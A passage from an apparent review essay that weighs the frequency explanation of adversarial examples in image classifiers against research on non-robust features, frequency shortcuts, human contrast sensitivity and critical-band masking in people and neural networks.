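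Wang and colleagues show eight CIFAR-10 test images, each split into low- and high-frequency components at r = 12. A network correctly labelled each original and its high-frequency component but mislabelled the low-frequency component, which people see as almost identical to the original. The researchers selected these images to illustrate the effect, so the examples show that a network can follow fine detail but not how often it does. They also tried splitting images by singular value decomposition, a common method of removing noise that separates an image's dominant patterns from its minor ones. Far fewer images then behaved in this way, which they took as a sign that the networks were using more than random noise.

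They also studied the order in which networks learn coarse structure and fine detail. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and another with randomly shuffled labels, and tested both on low-pass versions of their training images throughout training. The network with true labels got about 40% of the r = 4 images right within its first pass through the data. The network with shuffled labels needed three times as many passes to fit its training images and barely learned to label the r = 4 versions. Their explanation is that shuffling breaks the link between the label and the coarse structure, so the network has to memorise each image and treats all frequencies alike. With true labels, they argue, learning coarse structure reduces the loss fastest, and fine detail raises the accuracy later.

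Their test of object detection, in which a model has to find objects as well as name them, is harder to interpret. On 5,000 photographs from the COCO collection, a standard detector scored 35.6% in mean average precision, a combined measure of finding and naming. It scored 27.5% on low-frequency components at r = 128 and 10.7% on high-frequency components. In a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, a common size in COCO, a wave of 128 cycles repeats every four or five pixels. Small objects lose their outlines at that scale, and Wang and colleagues accept that a person might not recognise some of them either.

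They were more impressed by 1,684 photographs in which the detector recognised some objects better after low-pass filtering, for no visible reason. But almost any change to a photograph raises some detection scores and lowers others. Without a control, such as the same photographs with a little noise added, this result does not show that fine detail had interfered with detection.

### The robustness result at realistic attack sizes

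Wang and colleagues' Corollary 1, described earlier, concerns images whose label changes under low-pass filtering. It holds only if the attacker's limit ε exceeds the distance between such an image x and its low-pass version x_l.

The earlier estimate of that distance was for a single cutoff, but the same method works for any. If the pixel values have standard deviation σ and a share s(r) of their variance lies above the cutoff r, Parseval's theorem gives

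$$\text{root-mean-square change per pixel}=\sigma\sqrt{s(r)}$$

The L∞ distance cannot be smaller than this. With a 1/f² spectrum and σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the estimates are:

| Image width | Cutoff r | Variance removed | Root-mean-square change, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 4 | 52% | 46 |
| 32 pixels | 8 | 28% | 34 |
| 32 pixels | 12 | 14% | 24 |
| 32 pixels | 16 | 4% | 12 |
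| 224 pixels | 28 | 31% | 36 |
| 224 pixels | 56 | 17% | 26 |
| 224 pixels | 112 | 2% | 10 |

Attackers are usually limited to much smaller changes than this. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), for example, tries limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and uses 8 for its main results. It describes even those perturbations as small rather than invisible, because a minority are noticeable on close inspection. A limit of 8 steps is smaller than every distance in the table. A limit of 16 could be enough only in the two rows where the filter removes just the diagonal waves in the corners of the coefficient grid.

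Real photographs can be closer to their low-pass versions, because lenses, resizing and compression weaken the finest waves and some scenes have little contrast. For a 32-pixel image with σ = 0.15, the distance at r = 12 is 14 steps. Reducing it to 8 would require a σ of about 0.085, which means an image with very little contrast.

At r = 12, a limit of 8 steps lets an attacker move at most a third of the way from x to x_l. This weakens the fine detail by at most a third, and the corollary does not establish that the label changes by then. Yet projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.03, or about 8 steps, cut the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' network from 85.6% to 0.3% before they smoothed its filters as a defence. The corollary therefore does not explain vulnerability to small attacks, which is what researchers usually measure.

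### Useful features that small changes can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make a related argument without using frequency at all. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

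$$\mathbb E\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

and robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst change δ in an allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using such features as much as for using any others.

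The main experiment tests whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. For each training image, the researchers chose a target class, added a small adversarial perturbation that made a standard network classify the image as that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

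With random target classes, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, the scores were 87.9% and 96.6%. Robust features could account for a small part of this success, because a perturbation may also shift them slightly towards the target class. To guard against that, a second version of the experiment gave all images of one class the same wrong target, so any network that learned from robust features would give wrong answers in the test. The network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the right label in ordinary photographs.

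These results support one part of premise 3, that networks use predictive patterns people would not use, but they do not show where in the spectrum those patterns lie. Yin and colleagues thought the features in their nearly invisible high-pass images were probably related to those in the relabelled images, but this experiment did not test that.

There is reason to expect some overlap. In the two-wave classifier described earlier, the fine wave averages +0.08 in one class and −0.08 in the other. An attacker who can add 0.1 of that wave reverses its correlation with the label, while the coarse wave, which averages ±2, stays useful. Similarly, Ilyas and colleagues proved that for two classes with bell-shaped distributions and a fixed total variance, the attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, because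 their power falls steeply with frequency. If the result carries over to photographs, fine waves are natural targets because they are weak, whether or not people can see them. But a faint coarse pattern, such as a slight difference in average tint between two classes, would be fragile for the same reason.

Non-robust features can also be entangled with robust ones rather than forming a separate, hidden signal. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small predictive patterns of this kind from artefacts of a dataset. The high-frequency part of an object's outline could be an example, because the same edge also contributes to the coarse shape.

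Some adversarial examples may not involve useful features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to commentators, Ilyas and colleagues add that a dataset can contain useful non-robust features that a given model never learns.

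### Frequency shortcuts

Research on frequency shortcuts examines more directly which frequencies a network uses. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) generated 32-pixel images in four classes, one of which contained waves from only a quarter of the frequency range. The network learned that class first whichever quarter they chose, even the one with the highest frequencies. So networks do not always start with coarse structure. They may do so on CIFAR-10 because its classes are easiest to tell apart by coarse structure.

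The same researchers then looked for shortcuts in a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They ranked frequencies by how much removing each one raised the loss, and kept the top 5% for each class. A ResNet-18 recognised 80% of zebras and 80% of Siamese cats from these frequencies alone, but only 8% of airliners and no wagons. The network also classified 12% of pictures of other things as zebras when they were reduced to the zebra frequencies, and it labelled a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra.

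Shortcuts can also depend on shape. After training on pictures with altered textures, the network recognised 98% of Siamese cats from their top 5% of frequencies, but it also mistook 55% of the other images for Siamese cats.

Five per cent of an image's frequencies can hold most of its variance or very little, depending on which frequencies they are. In a 224-pixel photograph with a 1/f² spectrum, the lowest 5% of the coefficients hold about 70% of the variance. A shortcut is therefore evidence for premise 3 only if it uses high frequencies.

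Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, extended the search for shortcuts to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found them in both convolutional networks and transformers. Most corresponded to textures. In an extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of window screens in whole photographs and 94% when only about 5% of the frequencies were kept.

They also attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Under this attack, accuracy was higher on classes with shortcuts than on other classes, and the network with the most shortcuts was the most robust of the four they tested. This is weak evidence against the idea that relying on a few superficial frequencies makes a network easy to fool, because the networks were also more accurate on the shortcut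 classes without any attack, and a single-step attack misses many adversarial examples that a longer search finds.

The original argument fits better when the task is telling real faces from computer-generated ones, because the two differ at high frequencies in ways that people can hardly see. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, also built an artificial version of the problem. They took 20,000 photographs of faces and added two marks to half of them, a fine pattern of darkened rows and a small white square. Either mark was enough to separate the two halves. A small transformer attended to the rows and ignored the square. After the researchers smoothed the rows away, it attended to the square and was still 99.8% accurate. The comparison was uneven, because the rows filled the image and the square covered less than 0.5% of it.

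Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found the opposite preference in tasks that depend on texture more than shape, including classifying tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces, and recognising AI-generated images. Ordinary networks got most of their accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies. Removing those frequencies from both the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%, not much more than the variation between training runs.

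Extra information cannot hurt an ideal learner, so the coarse structure must have led the networks to a worse solution. Şirin and colleagues attribute this to shading and camera effects, which are few and easy to learn, whereas fine texture consists of many small features that take longer to learn. Smaller networks, transformers and some large pretrained models behaved the same way. In these tasks, premise 3 is nearly the opposite of what happened, because the classifiers made little use of fine detail that would have helped them.

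## Human contrast sensitivity and whether trained networks develop it

Premise 2 is that people do not perceive or use fine detail. Whether they perceive a pattern depends on its contrast and on how fine it appears in their field of view. Vision scientists have measured this relationship since the 1950s.

### How sensitivity varies with frequency

The usual test pattern is a grating, a set of stripes whose luminance (the physical measure of brightness) rises and falls as a sine wave. Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, defined its contrast as

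$$m=\frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{2\bar L}$$

where L̄ is the mean luminance. A uniform grey field has a contrast of 0, and stripes whose darkest parts are completely black have a contrast of 1. The threshold is the lowest contrast at which a person can detect the grating, and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. Someone who can just detect stripes with a contrast of 0.5% has a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) plots sensitivity against spatial frequency in cycles per degree.

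Campbell and Robson displayed their gratings on a cathode-ray tube with a mean luminance of 500 candelas per square metre, brighter than most computer monitors. The grating appeared and vanished once every two seconds while the observer adjusted its contrast until it was barely detectable. Each threshold came from five or ten such settings. Campbell and Robson were the only observers, though their results were very similar.

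Sensitivity to a grating 2 degrees across was highest at 4 cycles per degree and fell at lower and higher frequencies. Part of the fall at low frequencies was due to the grating's small size, since sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree was much higher when the grating covered 10 degrees. At one ten-thousandth of the luminance, people were less sensitive overall and the curve shifted towards coarser stripes. There is therefore no single human contrast sensitivity function. The model in *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) predicts sensitivity from a pattern's spatial frequency, colour, area, luminance, change over time and distance from the centre of gaze.

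Campbell and Robson could still measure contrast thresholds at 35 cycles per degree. People with good eyesight can detect bright, full-contrast stripes up to about 50 or 60 cycles per degree. The light-detecting cones at the centre of the retina are packed just closely enough to sample stripes of roughly that fineness.

One of their experiments comes close to what premise 2 describes. A square-wave grating, which has hard-edged stripes, is the sum of a sine wave and weaker sine waves at three, five, seven and more times its frequency. The observers could distinguish it from a plain sine wave only when the wave at three times the frequency reached its own detection threshold. For stripes of 8 cycles per degree, this took about 40 times the contrast needed to detect the stripes. So a person can see a pattern clearly and still miss the fine detail that makes its edges sharp. The wave at three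 times the frequency has a third of the main wave's amplitude, so the result also implies that the threshold is about 13 times higher at 24 cycles per degree than at 8.

Viewing time also affects the threshold. *Sustained and Transient Mechanisms in Human Vision* (Legge, 1978) measured thresholds for gratings shown for between 18 and 3,000 milliseconds. For all but the coarsest gratings, thresholds kept falling until the grating had been on the screen for about a second. A perturbation that people miss at a glance may therefore be visible when they look for longer. Kelly (1979) found that the contrast sensitivity curve keeps its shape but shifts towards lower frequencies as a pattern moves faster across the retina.

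### The eye's optics and the nervous system

Blur in the eye reduces the contrast of fine stripes before they reach the retina. To separate this loss from later ones, researchers can use interfering beams of light to form stripes directly on the retina, where most optical defects do not affect them. The observer compares these stripes with an ordinary grating of the same apparent contrast. The difference in physical contrast between the two is the loss caused by the optics alone, as Campbell and Gubisch explained in 1966.

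Better optics would not let people see much finer patterns. Williams (1985) cites several experiments in which bypassing the eye's optical blur hardly improved the finest detail people could resolve. Williams, Sekiguchi and Brainard (1993), in *Color, contrast sensitivity, and the cone mosaic*, compared people with an ideal observer, a calculation of the best performance possible with the light the cones catch. They found that neural factors influence both the height and the shape of the contrast sensitivity function (CSF).

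In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) attribute the fall in sensitivity at low frequencies to a different cause, lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring nerve cells suppress one another. This makes people less sensitive to gradual changes in lighting, which helps them recognise an object whether it is in sun or shade.

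### From cycles per image to cycles per degree

If an image spans θ degrees of the visual field, a wave with a given number of cycles per image has

$$f_{\text{degree}}=\frac{f_{\text{image}}}{\theta},\qquad \theta=2\arctan\frac{w}{2d}$$

where w is the width of the image and d is the viewing distance. An image just over 3 cm wide, viewed from 60 cm, spans 3 degrees. The table gives some conversions.

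| Image width | Visual angle | Finest horizontal wave (cycles per degree) | Wave of 12 cycles per image (cycles per degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1.5° | 75 | 8 |
| 224 pixels | 3° | 37 | 4 |
| 224 pixels | 8° | 14 | 1.5 |
| 32 pixels | 0.5° | 32 | 24 |
| 32 pixels | 3° | 5.3 | 4 |
| 32 pixels | 8° | 2 | 1.5 |

At 3 degrees, the finest detail in a 224-pixel photograph is at 37 cycles per degree, where people need a lot of contrast to see anything. The finest detail in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image of the same size is at 5.3, close to the human peak. (This assumes that the computer enlarges the image smoothly. If it shows the pixels as square blocks, the edges of the blocks add finer waves that were not in the original.)

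Whether people perceive only the low-frequency component of an image, as Wang and colleagues claim in their statement of the five-premise argument, depends on how large the image appears. They split CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 12 cycles per image. When the image spans 3 degrees of visual angle, that cutoff is 4 cycles per degree, so their "high-frequency component" starts at about the frequency people detect best. When the image is a thumbnail half a degree wide, the cutoff is 24 cycles per degree, and much of the component may be too faint to see.

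Whether people can see stripes also depends on their contrast. Stripes that rise and fall by 8 of the 255 brightness steps around mid-grey have a contrast of 6% in pixel values. Screens convert pixel values to light nonlinearly, so under the usual standard, sRGB, the luminance contrast is about 13.5%. At the peak of the contrast sensitivity function, where the threshold is about 0.5%, these stripes would have 27 times the contrast a person needs to detect them. At 37 cycles per degree, they might be invisible. If the threshold at 8 cycles per degree is also about 0.5%, Campbell and Robson's square-wave result implies a threshold of about 7% at 24 cycles per degree, and the threshold at 37 is higher still.

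An attack usually spreads its change over many frequencies, which leaves less contrast at each. Suppose random noise moves every pixel of a mid-grey, 224-pixel image up or down by 8 steps, and the image spans 3 degrees. Only about 0.9% of the noise's total energy lies between 7 and 14 cycles per image, which is 2.3 to 4.7 cycles per degree. That share still has a root-mean-square contrast of about 1.3%, compared with 0.35% for a grating at the 0.5% threshold. Thresholds for noise and gratings differ, but people may well see this noise on a plain background from its coarse part alone. If a 32-pixel image spans the same 3 degrees, about 59% of the noise energy lies between 2.7 and 5.3 cycles per degree, with a contrast of about 10%.

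People can sometimes see high-frequency perturbations. They miss much of the finest detail in large photographs shown on a small part of a screen, but are well able to see it in CIFAR-10 images at a comfortable viewing size.

### Patterns on busy backgrounds and patterns well above threshold

People find a pattern harder to detect when another pattern of similar frequency and orientation is present, an effect called contrast masking. A perturbation that would be visible on plain grey or against a clear sky may therefore be invisible in a photograph of grass. In a typical experiment, participants look for a test pattern on top of a masking grating or masking noise. Once the mask is strong enough to see, the test pattern needs more contrast to be detected as the mask gets stronger. A very faint mask can make the test pattern easier to detect, provided its stripes line up with the test pattern's.

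The CSF is also a poor guide to how strong a clearly visible pattern looks. In 1975, Georgeson and Sullivan asked people to adjust one grating until its contrast appeared to match that of another at 5 cycles per degree. According to Cai and colleagues, who used the data as a benchmark, the matches followed the CSF for faint gratings, but at high contrast people matched the physical contrast fairly accurately at every frequency. This contrast constancy helps objects keep the same appearance as a person walks away from them, even though their frequencies in cycles per degree rise. Fine detail that is well above threshold looks about as strong as coarse structure, so it is misleading to picture human vision as a filter that always weakens fine detail.

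The Campbell-Robson chart, a textbook demonstration, shows a grating that gets finer from left to right and changes in contrast from bottom to top. The edge of the visible stripes is supposed to trace the viewer's own contrast sensitivity function (CSF). In *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity Function*, Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021) had 170 adults and children mark that edge, then measured their CSFs by a standard method and found that the two curves differed.

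### Do networks develop a similar curve?

Cai and colleagues argue that if networks trained on photographs develop a human-like contrast sensitivity function, its shape probably reflects the statistics of natural scenes, and that otherwise it probably reflects the physical limits of human eyes and nerves. The comparison could also show whether networks respond to fine patterns that are too faint for people to see, which is relevant to the frequency explanation of adversarial examples.

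A network's architecture does not force it to have a human-like contrast sensitivity curve. Reith and Wandell, in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (2019), trained a ResNet-18 to detect gratings in simulated sensor noise. Up to the sensor's Nyquist frequency, its sensitivity was on average only 2.86% below that of an ideal observer. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, was 63% below. In the journal version, Reith and Wandell (2020) report that the ResNet's sensitivity to certain complex textures was far below the optimum. Still, a convolutional network can learn to detect fine gratings about as well as the data allow, so a loss of sensitivity at high frequencies has to come from something other than the architecture, such as the training task.

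*Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2021) tested an old proposal that the human contrast sensitivity function comes from cleaning up the retinal image. The study used autoencoders, networks that output an image of the same kind as their input, and measured how much a grating changed that output. Networks trained to remove noise and optical blur developed human-like curves, but networks trained only to reproduce their input did not. The closest match to the human curve had a root-mean-square error of 11% of peak sensitivity. Deeper networks cleaned up the images better but had less human-like curves.

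In *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023) examined 240 networks that other researchers had trained on various tasks. They froze each network's weights and trained a linear classifier on its internal features to decide which of two natural images had the higher contrast. Then they gave the classifier pairs in which only one image contained a grating, and found the contrast at which it could pick out the image with the grating.

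As in people, the resulting curves rose and then fell with frequency for changes in luminance, and mainly fell for changes in colour. Networks trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise came closest to the human curves, but networks trained to recognise objects also had human-like curves. Akbarinia and colleagues concluded that deep networks model the human CSF "faithfully". They included autoencoding among the tasks that gave the best match, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that plain reconstruction was not enough.

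Cai and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion with 45 image encoders, the parts of large vision models that turn pictures into lists of numbers. They did not train a readout. They gave each encoder a test image and a reference, such as a grating patch and plain grey, and measured the angle between the two resulting lists F_T and F_R:

$$S_{ac}=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{F_T\cdot F_R}{\lVert F_T\rVert\,\lVert F_R\rVert}\right)$$

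A value of 0 means that the encoder responds to both images in the same way, apart from overall strength. The images were 224 pixels wide, and the researchers assumed 60 pixels per degree of visual angle, so each image spanned 3.7 degrees. They let the encoders take fractional pixel values because the steps in ordinary 8-bit images are often larger than human thresholds. For example, stripes that alternate between neighbouring pixel values around mid-grey have a luminance contrast of about 0.85%.

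If an encoder had a human-like contrast sensitivity function (CSF), all the gratings at human threshold would produce about the same small angle. None of the encoders behaved this way. DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled photographs, and the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion both responded most strongly to intermediate frequencies, but Stable Diffusion's encoder lost far more sensitivity at low frequencies than people do. OpenCLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, responded irregularly across frequencies.

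The encoders were more human-like with stronger patterns. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP followed the human masking data closely, especially with noise masks, and some versions matched or beat a quality metric built to imitate human vision. Both also showed approximate contrast constancy, except below 1 cycle per degree. At the highest frequencies they weakened patterns less than people do. Cai and colleagues suggest that training photographs are full of patterns that mask one another but rarely contain a barely visible pattern on a plain background.

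Across all nine tests, versions of DINOv2 came closest to people. But versions of the same model often had quite different scores, and these seemed unrelated to model size or performance on ordinary vision tasks.

### Asking a model whether it sees a pattern

Models that process both pictures and text allow a more direct test, because a researcher can simply ask them. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave eight small open models pictures of noise confined to a narrow frequency band and asked whether they contained a pattern. They used 25 wordings and 160 contrast levels. For each frequency and wording, they fitted a curve to the proportion of "yes" answers at contrast c:

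$$P(c)=1-e^{-(c/\alpha)^\beta}$$

The threshold is the contrast at which P(c) = 0.5. Averaged over the wordings, the correlation between the models' curves and the human CSF ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. No model matched the human curve in both shape and absolute sensitivity. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2.5-8B had the most human-like shapes, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.84, but the largest errors in absolute sensitivity. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the smallest error but a correlation of only 0.54. Most models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high frequencies.

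Some of the disagreement comes from the method. The contrast levels ran from 0 to 0.8 in steps of about 0.005, which is as large as the lowest human threshold, so the experiment could not have precisely measured a sensitivity much above 200. The fitted curve also assumes that a model never answers "yes" to a blank image, so a model that tends to answer "yes" regardless of the image will appear highly sensitive.

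### Whether the method produces the curve

People can report what they detect, but an encoder only outputs numbers, which the researcher has to turn into a decision. This step may shape the sensitivity curve. Cai and colleagues raise this objection to Akbarinia and colleagues' method, because a classifier trained to compare contrasts may add a bias. Fine waves are weak in natural images, so a classifier trained on those images may learn to weight the features accordingly.

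Akbarinia and colleagues trained the same kind of readout on every network, and the contrast sensitivity curves still varied with the task the network had learned, so the readout cannot fully explain the curves. But this does not show how much of their common shape, a rise followed by a fall, comes from the networks. Training the same readout on an untrained network or on the raw pixels would be a good control.

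Measuring distances between features requires no extra training, but the result still depends on how distance is measured. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues object that a distance between features need not correspond to perceived contrast. Cai and colleagues tried several distance measures and kept the angle between features because it agreed best with the human data. They chose their formula for contrast constancy in a similar way. These choices favour a human-like result, so the similarities they found are weaker evidence than they seem. Their negative result for contrast detection is stronger evidence, because the encoders failed to match people even with a measure chosen for its agreement with the human data.

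Asking the model in words removes the need for a readout but makes the result depend on the question. InternVL2.5 models often changed their answers when the wording changed, while LLaVA-1.5-7B was more consistent. Some of the 25 questions have different correct answers for the same picture. A person looking at a picture of faint noise could reasonably say "yes" to "Is there a noise on the image?" and "no" to "Is there a design on the image?" Averaging over such questions mixes what the model detects with how it interprets the words. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues reply that their method treats the model as a complete observer, as experiments on people do. This is an advantage, but experiments on people can avoid much of the ambiguity by asking which of two pictures contains the pattern.

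Another weakness is the comparison of peak frequencies. Networks have no viewing distance, so a peak at 4 cycles per degree depends on how many pixels are assumed to span a degree. Cai and colleagues chose 60, which they call arbitrary. At 30, the same response would peak at half the frequency. Li and colleagues rescaled their curves in both frequency and height to fit the human curve, so their 11% error measures only the similarity in shape.

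They also used gratings with contrasts of 7% and above, whereas the lowest human threshold is about 0.5%. Their curves therefore describe responses to patterns that people can often see easily. At such contrasts human perception approaches constancy, so a network that still weakens fine gratings in proportion to the CSF may be less like a person than the match suggests.

### Detecting a pattern and using it to classify

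Even if a network matched human contrast detection perfectly, it might use different frequencies from people to recognise objects. A linear readout can detect a grating from one layer's activations even when later layers don't use that information. Akbarinia and colleagues found human-like contrast sensitivity curves in early layers of some networks and in middle or final layers of others, so a curve from one layer may not describe the information that reaches the output.

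Discarding contrast can also help a classifier, since fog lowers the contrast of a cat photo without changing the correct label. *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (2018) reports that VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, coped with falling contrast better than two other networks. The study attributes this to the layers before the first pooling step, which shrinks the network's internal image. In networks with several convolutional layers before that step, the last of them was much more sensitive to contrast than the others and seemed to keep variations in contrast from reaching later layers. A network can thus respond strongly to contrast in one layer and still give the same label whether the contrast is high or low.

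An adversarial perturbation may also change a model's label without making the model more likely to indicate that a pattern is present, because the two outputs can depend on different combinations of its internal features. Filtering a network's input with the human CSF, or training it on a simulated infant's CSF, avoids this problem by changing the information the network receives.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found a link between detection and classification in two models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B. They took photographs from ten ImageNet classes and either added noise in one frequency band or weakened the image's content in that band, keeping the total pixel change equal across bands. Both kinds of change reduced classification accuracy most at the frequencies where the model was best at detecting patterns.

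The researchers call the added noise "adversarial", but it is random and not optimised against the model. The filtering test also does not isolate how much the model relies on each frequency band, because fine bands in photographs contain little energy. To change the pixels by the same amount, they had to remove a larger share of a fine band than of a coarse one.

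## The band of frequencies that people and networks use for recognition

The other half of premise 2 is that people do not use fine detail to recognise objects. Measurements of contrast sensitivity cannot test this. In the usual experiment, researchers add noise to one band of frequencies at a time and check whether people can still name the object. The band in which noise impairs recognition is called the recognition channel.

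### Critical-band masking

The method comes from research on hearing. In work published in 1940, Harvey Fletcher played people a tone together with a band of noise centred on it. Widening the band made the tone harder to hear, but only up to a certain width. Fletcher inferred that people hear a tone through a filter that passes only nearby frequencies.

Solomon and Pelli (1994) found in *The visual filter mediating letter identification* that people identify letters through the same narrow filter they use to detect gratings, even though letters contain useful information at many frequencies. Young and Smithson (2014) explain in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions on the channel* that an ideal observer would use all the low frequencies, so Solomon and Pelli attributed the lower edge of the human band to the visual system and not to the letters.

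Researchers disagree about how fixed this filter is. Majaj and colleagues reported in 2002 that people kept using the same band even when noise covered it and other bands were clear. Oruc and Landy found in *Letter identification* that people switch to another band if the noise is strong enough. They also showed that an ideal observer limited by the human contrast sensitivity function (CSF) appears to have a letter channel too, so a special mechanism may be unnecessary. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002) had raised the same question in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*. The channel is therefore best understood as the band people use under particular conditions, and they may be able to use others.

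### Fourteen people and 76 networks

Subramanian and colleagues extended the method to photographs and gave people and networks the same test. They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, such as dog, chair and clock, to greyscale images 224 pixels wide, and reduced the contrast to 20% of the original so that strong noise would not push pixel values out of range. To most of the images they added noise in one of the seven octave-wide bands described earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. Every octave of a typical photograph has about the same variance, so noise of a given strength is about equally strong relative to the image in each band.

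Fourteen people recruited online chose a category for each picture, with no time limit. The 76 networks had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and they included convolutional networks, transformers and adversarially trained models. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They scored these thresholds from 4 (for 0.02) down to 0 (for anything above 0.16), so that a high score means high sensitivity to noise, and fitted a Gaussian curve to the seven scores:

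$$f(x)=A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

x is the band number, from 0 to 6. The centre of the channel is 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image, and its width at half height is 2σ√(ln 4) octaves.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and centred at 39.6 cycles per image, so it ran from 28 to 56. The networks' channels were between 2.30 and 5.98 octaves wide. The published fits give these ranges for people and three of the networks:

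| Observer | Centre (cycles per image) | Width (octaves) | Range at half height (cycles per image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, averaged | 39.6 | 1.0 | 28–56 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 32 | 2.3 | 15–71 |
| ViT-L/16 | 33 | 3.0 | 11–94 |
| ResNet-50 | 39 | 4.0 | 10 to the image's limit |

Networks are therefore sensitive to noise at frequencies both above and below the human band. Noise at 14 cycles per image, which is coarser than anything in the human channel, impairs a ResNet-50 but hardly affects people. The frequency explanation of adversarial examples predicts extra sensitivity only to fine detail, so it does not account for this sensitivity to coarse patterns.

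The human result also fits premise 2 poorly. In their version of the five-premise argument, Wang and colleagues assume that people depend on coarse structure. But the band from 28 to 56 cycles is the second-finest octave in a 224-pixel image, and most of the image's variance is at lower frequencies. If people rely on that band, they ignore the finest detail, but they also make little use of coarse structure.

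### How narrow is the human channel?

The one-octave figure is less precise than it looks. With the published values (A = 4.00, μ = 4.50, σ = 0.42), the fitted human curve is at half its height in the bands centred on 28 and 56 cycles and almost zero in the other five. Its peak falls between these two bands, where there are no data, so the width of 1.00 octave is just the spacing between the bands. Fitting each person separately gave an average width of 1.43 octaves.

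The coarse scoring affects the networks' results too. DenseNet-169 and EfficientNet-B0 have identical fitted curves despite their quite different designs. The width at half height also depends on the strongest noise in the experiment, because a score of 0 means only that the threshold was above 0.16.

Members of the same group later reanalysed the answers of the same 14 people and found a wider human channel (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026, *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*). They modelled the probability of a correct answer on each trial, rather than fitting a curve to seven thresholds, and defined the channel as the range of frequencies where the noise power that halves accuracy is at most twice its minimum. By this measure the channel is 1.5 octaves wide and centred at about 14 to 19 cycles per image, at least an octave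 lower than the earlier estimate. The estimated channel can therefore fall in the middle of the spectrum or near its fine end, depending on how the same data are analysed.

Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli (2024), in *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition*, found that removing the background widened the median channel from 1 octave to about 1.5. They suggest that people partly use frequency to separate an object from its background.

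So does the size of the picture. For letters, Majaj and colleagues' rule, as Young and Smithson give it, is

$$\frac{f_{\text{channel}}}{10}=\left(\frac{f_{\text{stroke}}}{10}\right)^{2/3}$$

with both frequencies per degree of visual angle. The stroke frequency is the average number of lines that a horizontal slice through a letter crosses, divided by the letter's width. Doubling a letter's size halves its stroke frequency but divides the channel frequency by only 1.6, so people use detail about 1.26 times finer relative to the letter. Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, found the same two-thirds power law for photographs 3, 6 and 12 degrees wide, and a channel about 1.5 octaves wide. No single range in cycles per image therefore describes human recognition at every viewing distance.

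The gap between people and networks may also be smaller than the 2023 study suggests. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026) tested 18 networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that their bands were about two octaves wide on average. That is only half an octave wider than the newer human estimates, although the tasks differed.

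They also asked whether a wide channel is a fault or a sign that the network uses more of the information in the image, as an ideal observer would. Their ideal observers relied most on the lowest frequencies and progressively less on higher ones, whereas the networks neglected the lowest. The networks were also far from using all the available information. Their efficiency was about 0.00007, which means that an ideal observer could do the task with roughly 1/14,000 of the signal energy.

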